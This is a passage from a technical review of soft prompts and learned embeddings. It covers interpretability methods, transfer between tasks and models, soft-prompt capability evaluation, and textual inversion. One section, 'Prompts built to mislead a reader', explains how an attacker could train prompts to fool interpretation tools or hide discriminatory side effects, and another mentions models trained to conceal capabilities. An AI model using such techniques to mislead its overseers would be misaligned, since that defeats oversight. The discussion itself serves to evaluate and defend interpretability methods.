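| Synthetic classification | F1 | 0.68 | 0 |
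| General tasks | ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| General tasks | Similarity in meaning | 0.427 | 0.269 |
| SST-5 | Recall | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| TREC | Recall | 0.83 | 0.16 |

For the first two collections, the researchers chose a single pair of layers for InSPEcT using other tasks in the collection. The zeros suggest that one pair doesn't work well across tasks. For a prompt about musical instruments, InSPEcT just repeated the Shakespeare and Marlowe example from its target prompt. The method did much better on the datasets it was designed for, where it recovered every label for SST-2, AGNews and Subj.

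The translator could also translate prompts that didn't work well. A prompt for telling apart "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow" was only 41% accurate, but the translator listed all five words. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that this conflicts with the link between accuracy and readability that Ramati and colleagues reported. They suggest that the prompt may contain the right instructions but the model may fail to follow them. A simpler possibility is that the prompt makes all five words likely without helping the model choose among them.

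The researchers then used the translations of general tasks as prompts. For each task, they generated ten translations, chose the one that did best on the training examples, and tested it on new examples. The model's answers averaged a ROUGE-L of 0.22 with these translations, against about 0.7 with the soft prompts. By the researchers' calculation, the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, while InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%.

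Even the true instructions do badly by this measure, scoring 0.236 on the training tasks. A perfect translator would therefore also have kept only about a third of the soft prompts' performance, so this one, at 32%, seems to recover most of the benefit of a task description. The rest of a soft prompt's advantage must come from something that the instruction doesn't contain. Some of it may come from learning the exact wording and length of the expected answers from 450 training examples, which ROUGE-L rewards.

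Choosing the best of ten translations also helped, since the same translator scored 0.18 without it. But the translations worked at least as well with GPT-4o mini, a model from another company, so they are evidently ordinary language and don't depend on quirks of Llama.

About 84% of the translations did as well as or better than a generic prompt to predict the output. Some were badly wrong. For SST-5, the general translator described the task as sorting sentences into invitations, requests to retweet and other information. When InSPEcT fails, it often produces garbled or repetitive text, so a reader can tell that something went wrong, but a false translation in fluent English has no such visible sign of error.

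A more basic limit comes from the training targets. Nobody knows the full contents of a soft prompt, so Kongsomjit and colleagues used the task description as an approximation. They acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task, but not how the prompt makes the model solve it. Suppose one prompt makes the model grade film reviews by their tone, while another makes it rely on the names of famous actors. Both prompts would have the same training target, so the translator would learn to ignore the difference. The researchers propose building tasks out of known subtasks, so that a translator could learn to list the steps.

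### Soft prompts inside a sentence

InSPEcT and the translator both work on soft prompts that have already been trained. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, a post on one researcher's website, changes how the prompts are trained. The researcher placed the soft prompt inside short sentences such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "Please ___.", rather than in front of the user's message, and picked one of these sentences at random for each training step. The vectors had to work in every sentence, which should push them toward the meaning of a word or phrase.

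These four-vector prompts on Gemma 3 4B were first trained to imitate the instruction "Be concise." Training minimized the difference between the model's output distributions with the soft prompt and with the written instruction, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The ordinary soft prompt closed 97% of the original gap and the framed one 99%, so they reproduced the behaviour about equally well.

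The model described the two prompts very differently. When the researcher asked about the ordinary prompt, one answer mentioned being concise, but another was "Rewrite." and another described the instruction as continuing the text. For the framed prompt, the answers included "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise."

A second pair of prompts made the model respond in Spanish. With the ordinary prompt, all the descriptions were in Spanish and trailed off before naming the instruction. With the framed prompt, the model answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish." An ordinary soft prompt affects everything the model writes, including its attempt to describe the prompt. Framing apparently lets the model refer to the instruction without following it.

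The researcher looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics or patterns. Because these networks learn from ordinary text, they should reconstruct unfamiliar activations poorly. At layer 17, the reconstruction error for the ordinary "concise" prompt was about 50 times the error for random tokens. With framing, the error fell toward the level for random tokens.

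This is direct evidence that a soft prompt at the input of a real language model can produce off-manifold activations at the prompt's own positions. The effect depends on the target, however. The ordinary Spanish prompt was much closer to its framed version at every layer, yet the model couldn't describe it properly either. Unusual activations may contribute to bad descriptions, but they don't seem to fully explain them.

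The researcher also counted the features that each soft prompt shared with its target at layer 17.

| Target | Features active for the target | Shared by ordinary prompt | Shared by framed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Respond in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary style (steering vector) | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

For "Be concise.", the framed prompt activated features for brevity and summaries, while the ordinary prompt mostly activated features that respond to noise and anomalies. The framed prompt shares some of the most relevant features with the written instruction, but the overlap is only 36 out of 532, less than 7%, and the model still represents the two quite differently. The post's claim that the framed prompt decomposes into the same features as the instruction is therefore too strong.

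The last target had no written instruction. Instead, the researcher added a steering vector, a fixed direction, to the model's activations to make it write like a brooding literary narrator, and the soft prompts had to reproduce the effect. The framed prompt did worse than the ordinary one, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76%. Framing may therefore make a soft prompt less effective when the behaviour is hard to express in a phrase.

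The descriptions were also less clear. For the framed prompt, they included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and instructions to speak as apparently invented characters. These fit the style of the output, but the post includes no test of whether any of them reproduces it.

The feature counts for this target are weaker evidence than they look. The steering vector activated all 21 of the ordinary prompt's active features and 73 of the framed prompt's 92. The number of shared features rose at least partly because the framed prompt had more active features. None of the steering vector's most active features, which describe tone, appeared in either soft prompt.

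These results all come from one researcher's page and cover one small model and three targets. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter summary of the project, reports that framing also worked for a prompt that made the model give wrong answers, but gives no measurements. The result for "Be concise." is striking enough to be worth replicating with more tasks and several training runs for each.

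*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) puts a soft prompt where the system prompt normally goes and asks the model to repeat its system prompt word for word. The paper also supplies the first few words of the model's answer, which makes it harder for the model to refuse or change the subject.

### Learned words that a model can define

The post's method resembles earlier work on teaching a model a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a token to Gemma 3 4B's vocabulary and trained only its embedding. The new word always appeared in a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by an example of the desired behaviour. Its embedding is in effect a one-vector soft prompt with a fixed place in a sentence.

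The researchers trained words for seven simple behaviours, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They then asked the model for synonyms of each new word and asked it twelve more questions about the word's meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarized the answers as an instruction. The researchers checked these translations with a plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the request with the synonym or instruction. This tests faithfulness by performance, as *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* does.

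The table shows how far each replacement moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training data (100%).

| Behaviour | Starting word | Synonyms from the model | New word (%) | Written description (%) | Best synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 105 | 110 | 58 |
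| One-sentence answers | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 103 | 127 | 24 |

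On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap and the written descriptions closed 83%. Both figures are far higher than what the translations of Kongsomjit and colleagues retained, but these tasks are also much easier to put into words. "Give short answers" describes the behaviour almost completely, while a sentence about a classification task leaves more out.

Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the embedding's starting word more than its training. "Exact" and "precise" are synonyms of "accurate", and "solitary" and "lone" are synonyms of "single". Others, such as "lengthy" and "nonfunctional", must reflect what the embedding learned. So asking the model for synonyms doesn't always avoid the influence of the starting word, which also affects nearest-token projection.

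Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to a behaviour but still produce it. In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A faithful translation can therefore make little sense to a person, even when it is an ordinary English word.

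The flattery effect could have another source. The new word started at "single", and "unrivaled" is close to one sense of "single". Asking for "an unrivaled answer" might encourage extravagant language regardless of what the embedding had learned. Testing synonyms of the untrained starting word would show how much the training contributed.

The written descriptions have a similar complication, because the questions included the request that the word had been trained with, so the model's answers could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word that made the model overuse "like". Gemini may have detected how often "like" occurred in the answers, without finding any statement about it. Observing the model's output in this way would still be useful for studying a soft prompt, but it isn't evidence that the model can report what a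 vector means.

The post suggests that models can describe new words because the words are trained inside sentences. That is plausible, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't train a version without this framing for comparison. Not every method of reading soft prompts needs the framing, since InSPEcT could recover the labels even though Ramati and colleagues put their soft prompts in front of the input in the usual way. Framing seems to matter most when someone asks the model directly what the prompt means.

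### Whether soft prompts are inherently unreadable

These results have two main interpretations. One is that soft prompts aren't messages, so looking for their meaning in words is a mistake. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* compares them to a restricted form of fine-tuning and raises the possibility that they can't be usefully interpreted as prompts. The other interpretation is that a soft prompt's readability depends on how it was trained and on the method used to read it.

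The best recent evidence for the first position comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined a 256-vector prompt that gave a GPT-OSS model the mathematical skills of a version trained with reinforcement learning. They compared the models' predictions at every position in answers to 100 held-out problems. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the KL divergence between the two models, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results, which raised the probability of tokens such as "?", "But" and "Check". Written instructions to check and verify its work closed at most 2.1%, and a higher reasoning-effort setting closed none.

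Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". Their own description of the prompt, "it makes the model check its results", is a counterexample of sorts, because it is a message in words and apparently true. They show that such a description doesn't work as an instruction. They tested instructions that people wrote and didn't use InSPEcT or a trained translator, which might have found better ones.

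Still, the gap between 2.1% and 86.8% is large, and it fits the results for general tasks, where even the true instruction performed far worse than the soft prompt. Another reason to expect such a gap is the amount of information a vector can store. Kuratov and colleagues stored a long passage in a single vector, and a complete translation of that vector would have to be about as long as the passage, unless there were a shorter way to specify it. A one-sentence description of a 256-vector prompt might be true, but it would probably be a summary.

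The second position has good evidence against the stronger claim that soft prompts contain nothing readable. InSPEcT and the translator both recovered labels from prompts whose tasks they had not seen, and the two "Be concise." prompts affected behaviour almost identically, although the model could describe only one of them properly. But the clearest successes involve behaviours that already had a short description. The researcher trained the "concise" and Spanish prompts to imitate written instructions, so an exact translation was certain to exist. The steering vector might not have had an exact translation, and the results for it were weaker.

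A translation can also work well when the soft prompt contributes little to it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a control for this in its experiments on detecting objects in images. The model described the objects with a soft prompt active, and a second step summarized the descriptions as a text prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, while the same procedure with no soft prompt scored 12.2, so almost all of the result came from the procedure. The soft prompt added more on aerial images, where the original model was weak and the gain was 4.1 points.

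A similar control, such as prompting one task with the translation of another task's soft prompt, would help evaluate the translator. The translator may outperform a generic prompt partly because it writes sensible instructions for typical language tasks.

On balance, the second position fits the evidence better. Soft prompts contain human-readable information about their tasks, and training can make it easier to extract. There is little evidence yet that any method can fully describe a prompt that didn't begin as a written instruction.

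### Prompts built to mislead a reader

Waywardness would be a demanding test for these methods, but none of the experiments on InSPEcT, the translator, framed prompts or learned words includes it. A simple, direct test would be to take a prompt that grades film reviews but projects to a line of C++, and see whether the description mentions reviews or code.

InSPEcT has a reasonable chance of passing. It uses activations, and in some layer these must differ from the activations of the C++ line, or the model wouldn't grade reviews. In the early layers, though, they may still resemble those of the code, so the result could depend on which layer is used. The translator uses the input vectors instead. It was trained only on ordinary soft prompts, so if the vectors are very close to real words, it might translate those words instead. Training it on some wayward prompts might fix that.

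Framing offers less protection because it works only if whoever trains the prompt cooperates. Someone with something to hide could leave out the frame, or add a term to the loss that rewards false answers about what the prompt means. Adding such a term might also work against InSPEcT and the translator, since an attacker with a copy of either network can compute gradients through it.

Hidden side effects would be harder to detect than a hidden task. Khashabi and colleagues warned about a soft prompt that ranks résumés in a discriminatory way. A translator trained on task descriptions might report that this prompt ranks applicants by their qualifications, which would be true but would omit the discrimination. The SNLI experiment comes closest to testing this, because the researchers found traces of biases that nobody had written down. But they knew which words to look for from earlier studies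 of the dataset, and nobody had tried to conceal the biases.

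## What a working soft prompt shows about the model

A working soft prompt might call up a concept that the model learned from text, or it might exploit a quirk of the frozen network. Researchers have tried soft prompts on new subject matter, new tasks and new models, and checking whether a prompt still works after such a change can help tell the two explanations apart.

### New subject matter

Lester and colleagues trained T5 with either a soft prompt or full tuning on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. They then tested both versions on six other question-answering datasets with no further training. The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

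| Dataset | Source of the text | Full tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (training data) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

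The soft prompt trained on SQuAD generalized to textbooks and exams at least as well as full tuning did, which counts against the idea that it relied only on accidents of SQuAD's passages. The researchers suggest that a frozen model keeps its general understanding of language, while a fully tuned one can memorize words and patterns that are useful only in the training data.

The soft prompt beats full tuning by an average of 2.0 points on the six new datasets, but TextbookQA accounts for all of that lead. On the other five, full tuning is ahead by an average of 0.1 points. The paper also reports that the soft prompt gained more where the subject matter changed more, which fits TextbookQA and BioASQ but not DuoRC.

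The pattern was similar for recognizing paraphrases. After training on pairs of questions from Quora, the soft prompt scored 76.3% on pairs of news sentences, against 73.1% for full tuning. When the methods were trained on the news sentences and tested on the Quora questions, their scores were almost equal.

These results are weaker evidence of how the prompt works inside the model. The prompt's vectors are the same for every input, so any odd state they produce would also be present for the textbook questions. If that state makes the model copy a relevant phrase from the passage, it could still do so when the subject changes. Tests of generalization can still expose some brittle prompts, such as those tuned for untrained networks, which failed on sequences longer than the ones used in tuning.

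Freezing the model doesn't always prevent overfitting, either. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* trained soft prompts for a robot-control model on ten demonstrations of each task. On two tasks, the prompts raised the frozen model's success rate from 5% to 23.3% and 31.7%. But on a drawer-opening task, the prompt lowered success from 30% to 21.7%, even though it fitted the demonstrations well. Stopping the training early gave 45%. The researchers conclude that a fully trained prompt can override a skill the model already has. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop amounts to only five fewer successes with 60 trials per condition.

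The same paper has a clearer case of a prompt failing because the model lacked the necessary knowledge. With ten training images per dataset, neither soft prompts nor LoRA could make a general vision-language model find objects in medical images. Both scored below 1 out of 100 on a detection measure, while a specialist detector trained on the same images scored 35.3. This fits the idea that a soft prompt mostly draws on what the model has already learned.

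### New tasks

In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for 17 language tasks and used each one unchanged on the others. Prompts generally worked on tasks of the same type, such as sentiment analysis of different kinds of reviews, and sometimes beat the prompt trained for the target task. On tasks of a different type, they usually did no better than random vectors. A sentiment prompt therefore contains something useful for sentiment in general.

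Su and colleagues recorded which neurons each prompt activated in the model's top three layers and measured the overlap between prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. In T5-XXL, prompts trained for the same task from different random starts had an average overlap of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for prompts trained for different tasks.

Neuron overlap also predicted how well a prompt would transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.50 in RoBERTa-large and 0.37 in T5-XXL, slightly higher than the 0.45 and 0.34 reached by the best measure based on the vectors alone. The researchers conclude that a prompt's effect on the model matters more than where its vectors lie. They measured the neurons at the position where the model produces its answer, so some of the overlap may mean only that two prompts favour similar answer words, which is weaker than sharing a concept of sentiment.

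### New models

A soft prompt's failure to transfer between models is hard to interpret, because the directions in an embedding space are partly arbitrary. Suppose a model with embedding matrix E computes g(XE) from a text X. We can replace E with EQ, where Q is a rotation matrix, and make the rest of the model undo the rotation first. The new model gives the same output as the old one for every text. But a soft prompt P trained on the old model will probably fail in the new one, even if P expresses an ordinary concept, because the new model needs PQ instead.

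Copying a soft prompt directly from one model to another usually fails. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) tried this between models whose embeddings all had 768 numbers, and found that the prompts generalized extremely poorly. The exceptions were distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one. The paper suggests that copying worked there because the small model's embeddings started as copies of the larger model's.

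More recently, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* copied object-detection prompts from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B, with mixed results. The newer model's average score rose from 9.9 with no prompt to 10.7, while the same prompts reached 14.7 on their original model. On the newer model, the prompts raised scores on 13 datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and lowered them on seven, by an average of 3.1. In a separate comparison, the copied vectors did better than text descriptions of the same prompts on 18 of the 20 datasets. Some of the prompts' usefulness evidently transfers, perhaps because the two models have similar embedding spaces.

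Other studies first convert the prompt into the new model's embedding space. In *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) did this using token embeddings, since both models have one for every token. They learned a function that maps about 4,000 token embeddings from the old model to the new one, then applied it to the soft prompt. In another version, they wrote each prompt vector as a weighted sum of the old model's token embeddings, then applied the same weights to the new model's embeddings.

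They tested these methods on T5 models of two sizes, including copies of the smaller one trained from different random seeds. In the best settings, 88.9% of the converted prompts made the new model perform better than it did with no prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| New model | Dataset | No prompt | Random vectors | Converted prompt | Prompt trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
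| T5 Base | SST-2 | 59.2 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| T5 Base | IMDB | 65.6 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 94.2 |
| T5 Large | SST-2 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 95.5 |
| T5 Large | IMDB | 77.2 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 96.1 |

Random vectors are a necessary baseline. On IMDB with T5 Large, the converted prompts beat no prompt by about three points, but random vectors did slightly better still, so that gain is little evidence of what the prompts had learned. The evaluation also measured accuracy by taking whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability. When the model had to write its answer freely, converted prompts scored zero because the output wasn't a valid label, so a prompt's control over the form of the answer seems not to transfer.

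Training the original prompt for longer made conversion less reliable, even though the prompt was already within 2.25% of its best performance after 2,000 steps. Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues think that a prompt starts to overfit to the quirks of its model. If so, a prompt can contain a part that transfers and a part that exploits quirks, and the second part grows during training. Alternatively, the vectors may keep moving away from real tokens, and the conversion may become less accurate with distance because it was fitted only to tokens.

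Staying near words may make a soft prompt easier to convert, but many conversions still fail. On SST-2, prompts that started at the answer labels beat the no-prompt baseline in 50% of conversions, compared with 30% for prompts that started at random. Adding the waywardness penalty, which holds a prompt near a chosen text, raised the success rate of one conversion method from 56% to 61%, but accuracy was lower than with prompts that started at the labels.

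*Continuous Prompt Generation from Linear Combination of Discrete Prompt Embeddings* (2023) builds soft prompts as weighted sums of the embeddings of whole written prompts. The same combination could in principle be rebuilt in any model, but the paper uses only BART and doesn't test transfer. Its printed examples have losses of about 8. If these are averages per token, the model gave the correct tokens a typical probability of about 0.03%, so these prompts barely worked even in BART.

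Su and colleagues had more success when they trained a small network to convert prompts for RoBERTa-large into prompts for the much larger T5-XXL. They trained it on a single task, either judging the sentiment of laptop reviews or MNLI, where the model decides how two sentences are related. Then they used it to convert prompts for other tasks. The table gives T5-XXL's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Random vectors | Converter trained on laptop reviews | Converter trained on MNLI | Prompt trained on T5-XXL |
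|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 49.0 | 89.3 | 48.8 | 97.4 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 49.7 | 82.9 | 49.7 | 96.5 |
| SNLI (sentence relations) | 31.9 | 33.6 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| QNLI (question and answer pairs) | 49.3 | 50.7 | 82.7 | 95.2 |

The converter worked only for tasks of the type it was trained on. This might mean that the two models share a representation of sentiment, but the converter could also have learned to produce a general sentiment prompt regardless of its input. Feeding it random vectors instead of RoBERTa prompts would test the second explanation.

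Su and colleagues trained an earlier version of the converter to reproduce the vectors of a prompt trained directly on T5-XXL. It succeeded on the training task and fell to chance on the others, which is some evidence that its output depended on the prompt it received.

Later methods are more general. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) converts prompts through a shared space of relative positions and finds that combining prompts from several source models makes transfer more reliable. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) reports significantly better results from training the prompt on a compressed version of the target model. Using a compressed version makes the source and target models more alike, which is consistent with the success of copying prompts between distilled models.

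These studies suggest that some of what a soft prompt encodes is shared between models. They don't show how much, because a poor result could mean either that the prompt relies on quirks of its original model or that the conversion to the new model was bad.

### Counting vectors to measure a capability

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes using soft prompts to measure how close a model is to a given behaviour. Failing to elicit a capability with written prompts doesn't show that the model lacks it, because another prompt might have worked. Gradient descent on a soft prompt searches more thoroughly. It also uses the same kind of gradients that trained the model, so the model's capabilities should be hard to hide from it.

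The measure is the number of vectors the behaviour requires. If L(n) is the loss after training a prompt of n vectors, the conditional distance to a behaviour is

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

where T is the loss that counts as success. When there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the point of saturation, where another vector barely helps:

S = the smallest n for which L(n) − L(n + 1) ≤ ε

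The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would make the condition true whenever the loss falls. A behaviour that needs only one vector is easily accessible to the model. If no number of vectors is enough, the behaviour may be impossible to produce through the input.

The tests used small Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The table gives the loss for the largest model in each test, which has 160 million parameters for chess and 410 million for the other tests.

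| Task | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Pathfinding | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
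| Chess | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Next-token prediction was a check on the method. The models had already trained on this task with the same data, so a soft prompt shouldn't improve their performance, and none did. Repeating a token was easy, and longer strings required more prompt vectors.

In the pathfinding test, the model received an 8 × 8 board with obstacles and had to write the moves from one point to another. The example routes included wasted and invalid moves, and the soft prompt encoded how many. One vector removed most of the loss, but part of that gain may come from learning the answer format. Guessing evenly among four directions would give a loss of 1.39, not far from the 1.08 that one vector achieved. The best possible loss is also unknown, because nobody can fully predict a route with random detours. The losses therefore don't show how well the models could find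 a path.

Predicting chess moves from online games, given the players' ratings, needed many more vectors. The 70-million-parameter model stopped improving at around 512 vectors, while the larger one was still improving slightly at 1,024, with a loss of 0.91. Even then, it struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no real ability to play chess, only fragments of other skills that a long prompt could repurpose.

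Larger models generally needed fewer vectors, as in the experiments by Lester and colleagues. The counts aren't directly comparable, because larger models also use longer vectors, with 1,024 numbers in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and 512 in the smallest. But twice the length can't explain why one vector in the larger model gave a lower loss than 64 in the smallest in the test of predicting eight places ahead.

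### Whether the optimizer supplies the behaviour

Some behaviours that vectors can produce may be impossible to produce with text. Bailey and colleagues object that soft prompts exploit the model. Nordby accepts this description, because the purpose is to exploit everything the input allows and count how much prompting that takes. But a low count shows only that some input produces the behaviour, and ordinary users can't enter vectors.

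The behaviour may also come from the optimizer, as it did when Kuratov and colleagues stored hundreds of random words in a single vector. The model had never learned that text, yet the distance to it is one by Nordby's measure.

Nordby's tests guard against the simplest version of this problem by measuring loss on examples not used in training. A chess prompt can't do well on new games by storing old ones, but it could store common openings or the most frequent moves, and it had plenty of room for them. In the chess and pathfinding tests, a small network generated each vector from the given conditions. For the 70-million-parameter model, a chess prompt of 1,024 vectors required training about 68 million parameters, nearly as many as the model itself has. For any one pair of ratings, the model received about 524,000 numbers.

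One reply to both objections is that the result still gives an upper bound on how well text prompts can do. Every text prompt of n tokens is also a soft prompt of n vectors, so the best soft prompt of that length must do at least as well as the best text. If the best soft prompt fails, no text of the same length can succeed. In practice, training may not find the best soft prompt, so a failed search is weaker evidence than this argument suggests. Nordby's 64-vector prompt for pathfinding did worse than the 16-vector one, and most of the training runs stopped before converging.

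A successful search needs controls to separate what the model had already learned from what the optimizer added. Suppose a model needs four vectors to answer questions on a dangerous subject, while a model with the same architecture, trained without that subject, needs 64. The optimizer could supply answers equally well in both cases, so most of the difference must come from what the first model had learned. A second control could use a model that has the capability but was trained to conceal it, to check that the search can find hidden capabilities.

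Nordby's paper has no such calibration for chess or pathfinding, but one experiment comes close. It trained separate soft prompts to make TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and a version tuned for chat predict ordinary web text. With 64 vectors, the chat model's loss fell from 2.334 to 2.294, and the original model's fell from 2.310 to 2.285. The original model had no chat tuning to undo, so about 60% of the chat model's improvement could have come from adapting to the new dataset. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.025 to 0.009, which is better evidence that the prompt partly reversed the tuning than the chat model's improvement alone. Researchers have also optimized input embeddings to test safety training and to make models more resistant to attack.

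## Learned words in models that generate and recognize images

A vector trained for an image generator is easier to interpret than a soft prompt that makes a language model label film reviews correctly. The labels reveal little about what the prompt's vectors represent, whereas the generator draws a picture from its vector. If that vector represents a particular teapot, the teapot appears in the picture. Researchers can therefore check whether a vector that clearly represents something also resembles the embedding of the word for it.

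### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which lets a frozen image generator draw a specific object, such as a user's cat, based on three to five photographs of it. The method adds a made-up word, S*, to the generator's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, v.

Their generator was a latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters. A model of this kind compresses images into smaller arrays of numbers and learns to remove random noise from those arrays, guided by a text. Each training step of textual inversion has four parts:

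1. Choose one of the photographs and compress it into an array z.
2. Add random noise ε to z. A randomly chosen time t sets the amount, and the result is z_t.
3. Put S* in a neutral sentence y, such as "A photo of S*", and have the frozen model predict the noise.
4. Adjust v to make the prediction more accurate.

The aim is to find

v* = the v that minimizes the average of |ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))|²

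where c(y) is the text encoder's output for the sentence and ε_θ is the predicted noise. The model predicts noise better when the text describes the picture, so the loss rewards an embedding that captures what the photographs have in common. Gal and colleagues started v at the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture", and trained it for 5,000 steps.

A single vector captured details that people had trouble describing. The researchers asked people to write captions of up to 12 or 30 words that would help an artist recreate each object. Pictures generated from the captions had the object's main features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. The learned word reproduced these finer features better.

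The learned words also worked in new sentences. The model could put food in a bowl it had learned a word for, and recolour a Furby toy to suit an album cover while keeping the toy's bird-like head. The training sentences were all neutral, so the model must have combined the new vector with what it already represented about bowls and toys.

Later work found learned words that combine less well with other words. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines one whose embedding was more than 50 times as long as that of an average attribute word, and suggests that such a long vector could outweigh the words around it. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) reports that the embeddings of real tokens in CLIP's text encoder have lengths of about 0.25 to 0.45. Its method rescales learned vectors to a normal length, which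 makes the pictures easier to edit through text. Learned embeddings can also point in unusual directions. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, the embedding learned for a cat moved away from the directions of "cat" and "kitten" during ordinary training.

### Anchoring a learned word to an unrelated one

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned word can work when it has to stay close to the wrong real word. Khashabi and colleagues had asked the same question about GPT-2, but they penalized distance from the real word, while Trabucco and colleagues strictly capped it.

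They tested three models that take text as input:

- Stable Diffusion 2.1, which draws images from text;
- OWL-v2, which finds the objects that a text names and puts boxes around them;
- a CLIP-type classifier from a project called Data Filtering Networks, which matches images with texts.

The experiments used ten randomly chosen concepts from each of four image datasets (ImageNet, DreamBooth, COCO and PASCAL VOC), with eight training images per concept. The ten anchors for each dataset were the names of its concepts, with a close substitute for any name longer than one token, such as "hat" for "sombrero".

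Training started at an anchor's embedding a and kept the learned vector v within the limit

|v − a| / |a′ − a| ≤ δ

where a′ is the embedding of the token nearest to the anchor. If a step took v beyond the limit, the procedure moved it back to the boundary. With three models, 40 concepts, ten anchors and four values of δ (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), the experiment produced 4,800 learned embeddings. The paper's settings list four vectors per concept, so each "embedding" is apparently a short soft prompt.

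At δ = 0.5, the vector can move at most half the distance from the anchor to the nearest other token, so no other token can be closer to the vector than the anchor is.

Performance levelled off at that distance cap in all three models. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Vectors near "vase" and "candle" produced nearly identical pictures of a toy duck. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that capped vectors performed as well as vectors trained with no cap.

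The researchers call this scattering of solutions "fracturing". The earlier version also describes the vectors that produce a given concept as a disconnected set, which goes beyond the evidence. Even if one vector that produces a vase lies near "cat" and another lies near "clock", a continuous path of such vectors could still connect them. To test this, the researchers would have to search for intermediate vectors that also produce a vase.

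At δ = 0.5, an anchor that named another concept worked about as well as the target's own name. But the measure for generated images was coarse, because a separate CLIP model only decided which of the dataset's ten concepts each picture showed. That model was 89% to 99% accurate on real images, so it could reliably tell a cat from a vase, but the score didn't reflect how closely a picture matched a particular cat. A related anchor might still help reproduce such details, which is the main purpose of textual inversion.

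### From strawberry to sombrero

To see where the anchor's influence ends, Trabucco and colleagues generated images using the output of only the first N layers of Stable Diffusion's 24-layer text encoder. They used a vector trained to produce a sombrero but held near "strawberry". The images showed strawberries when N was small and sombreros only when N was close to 24.

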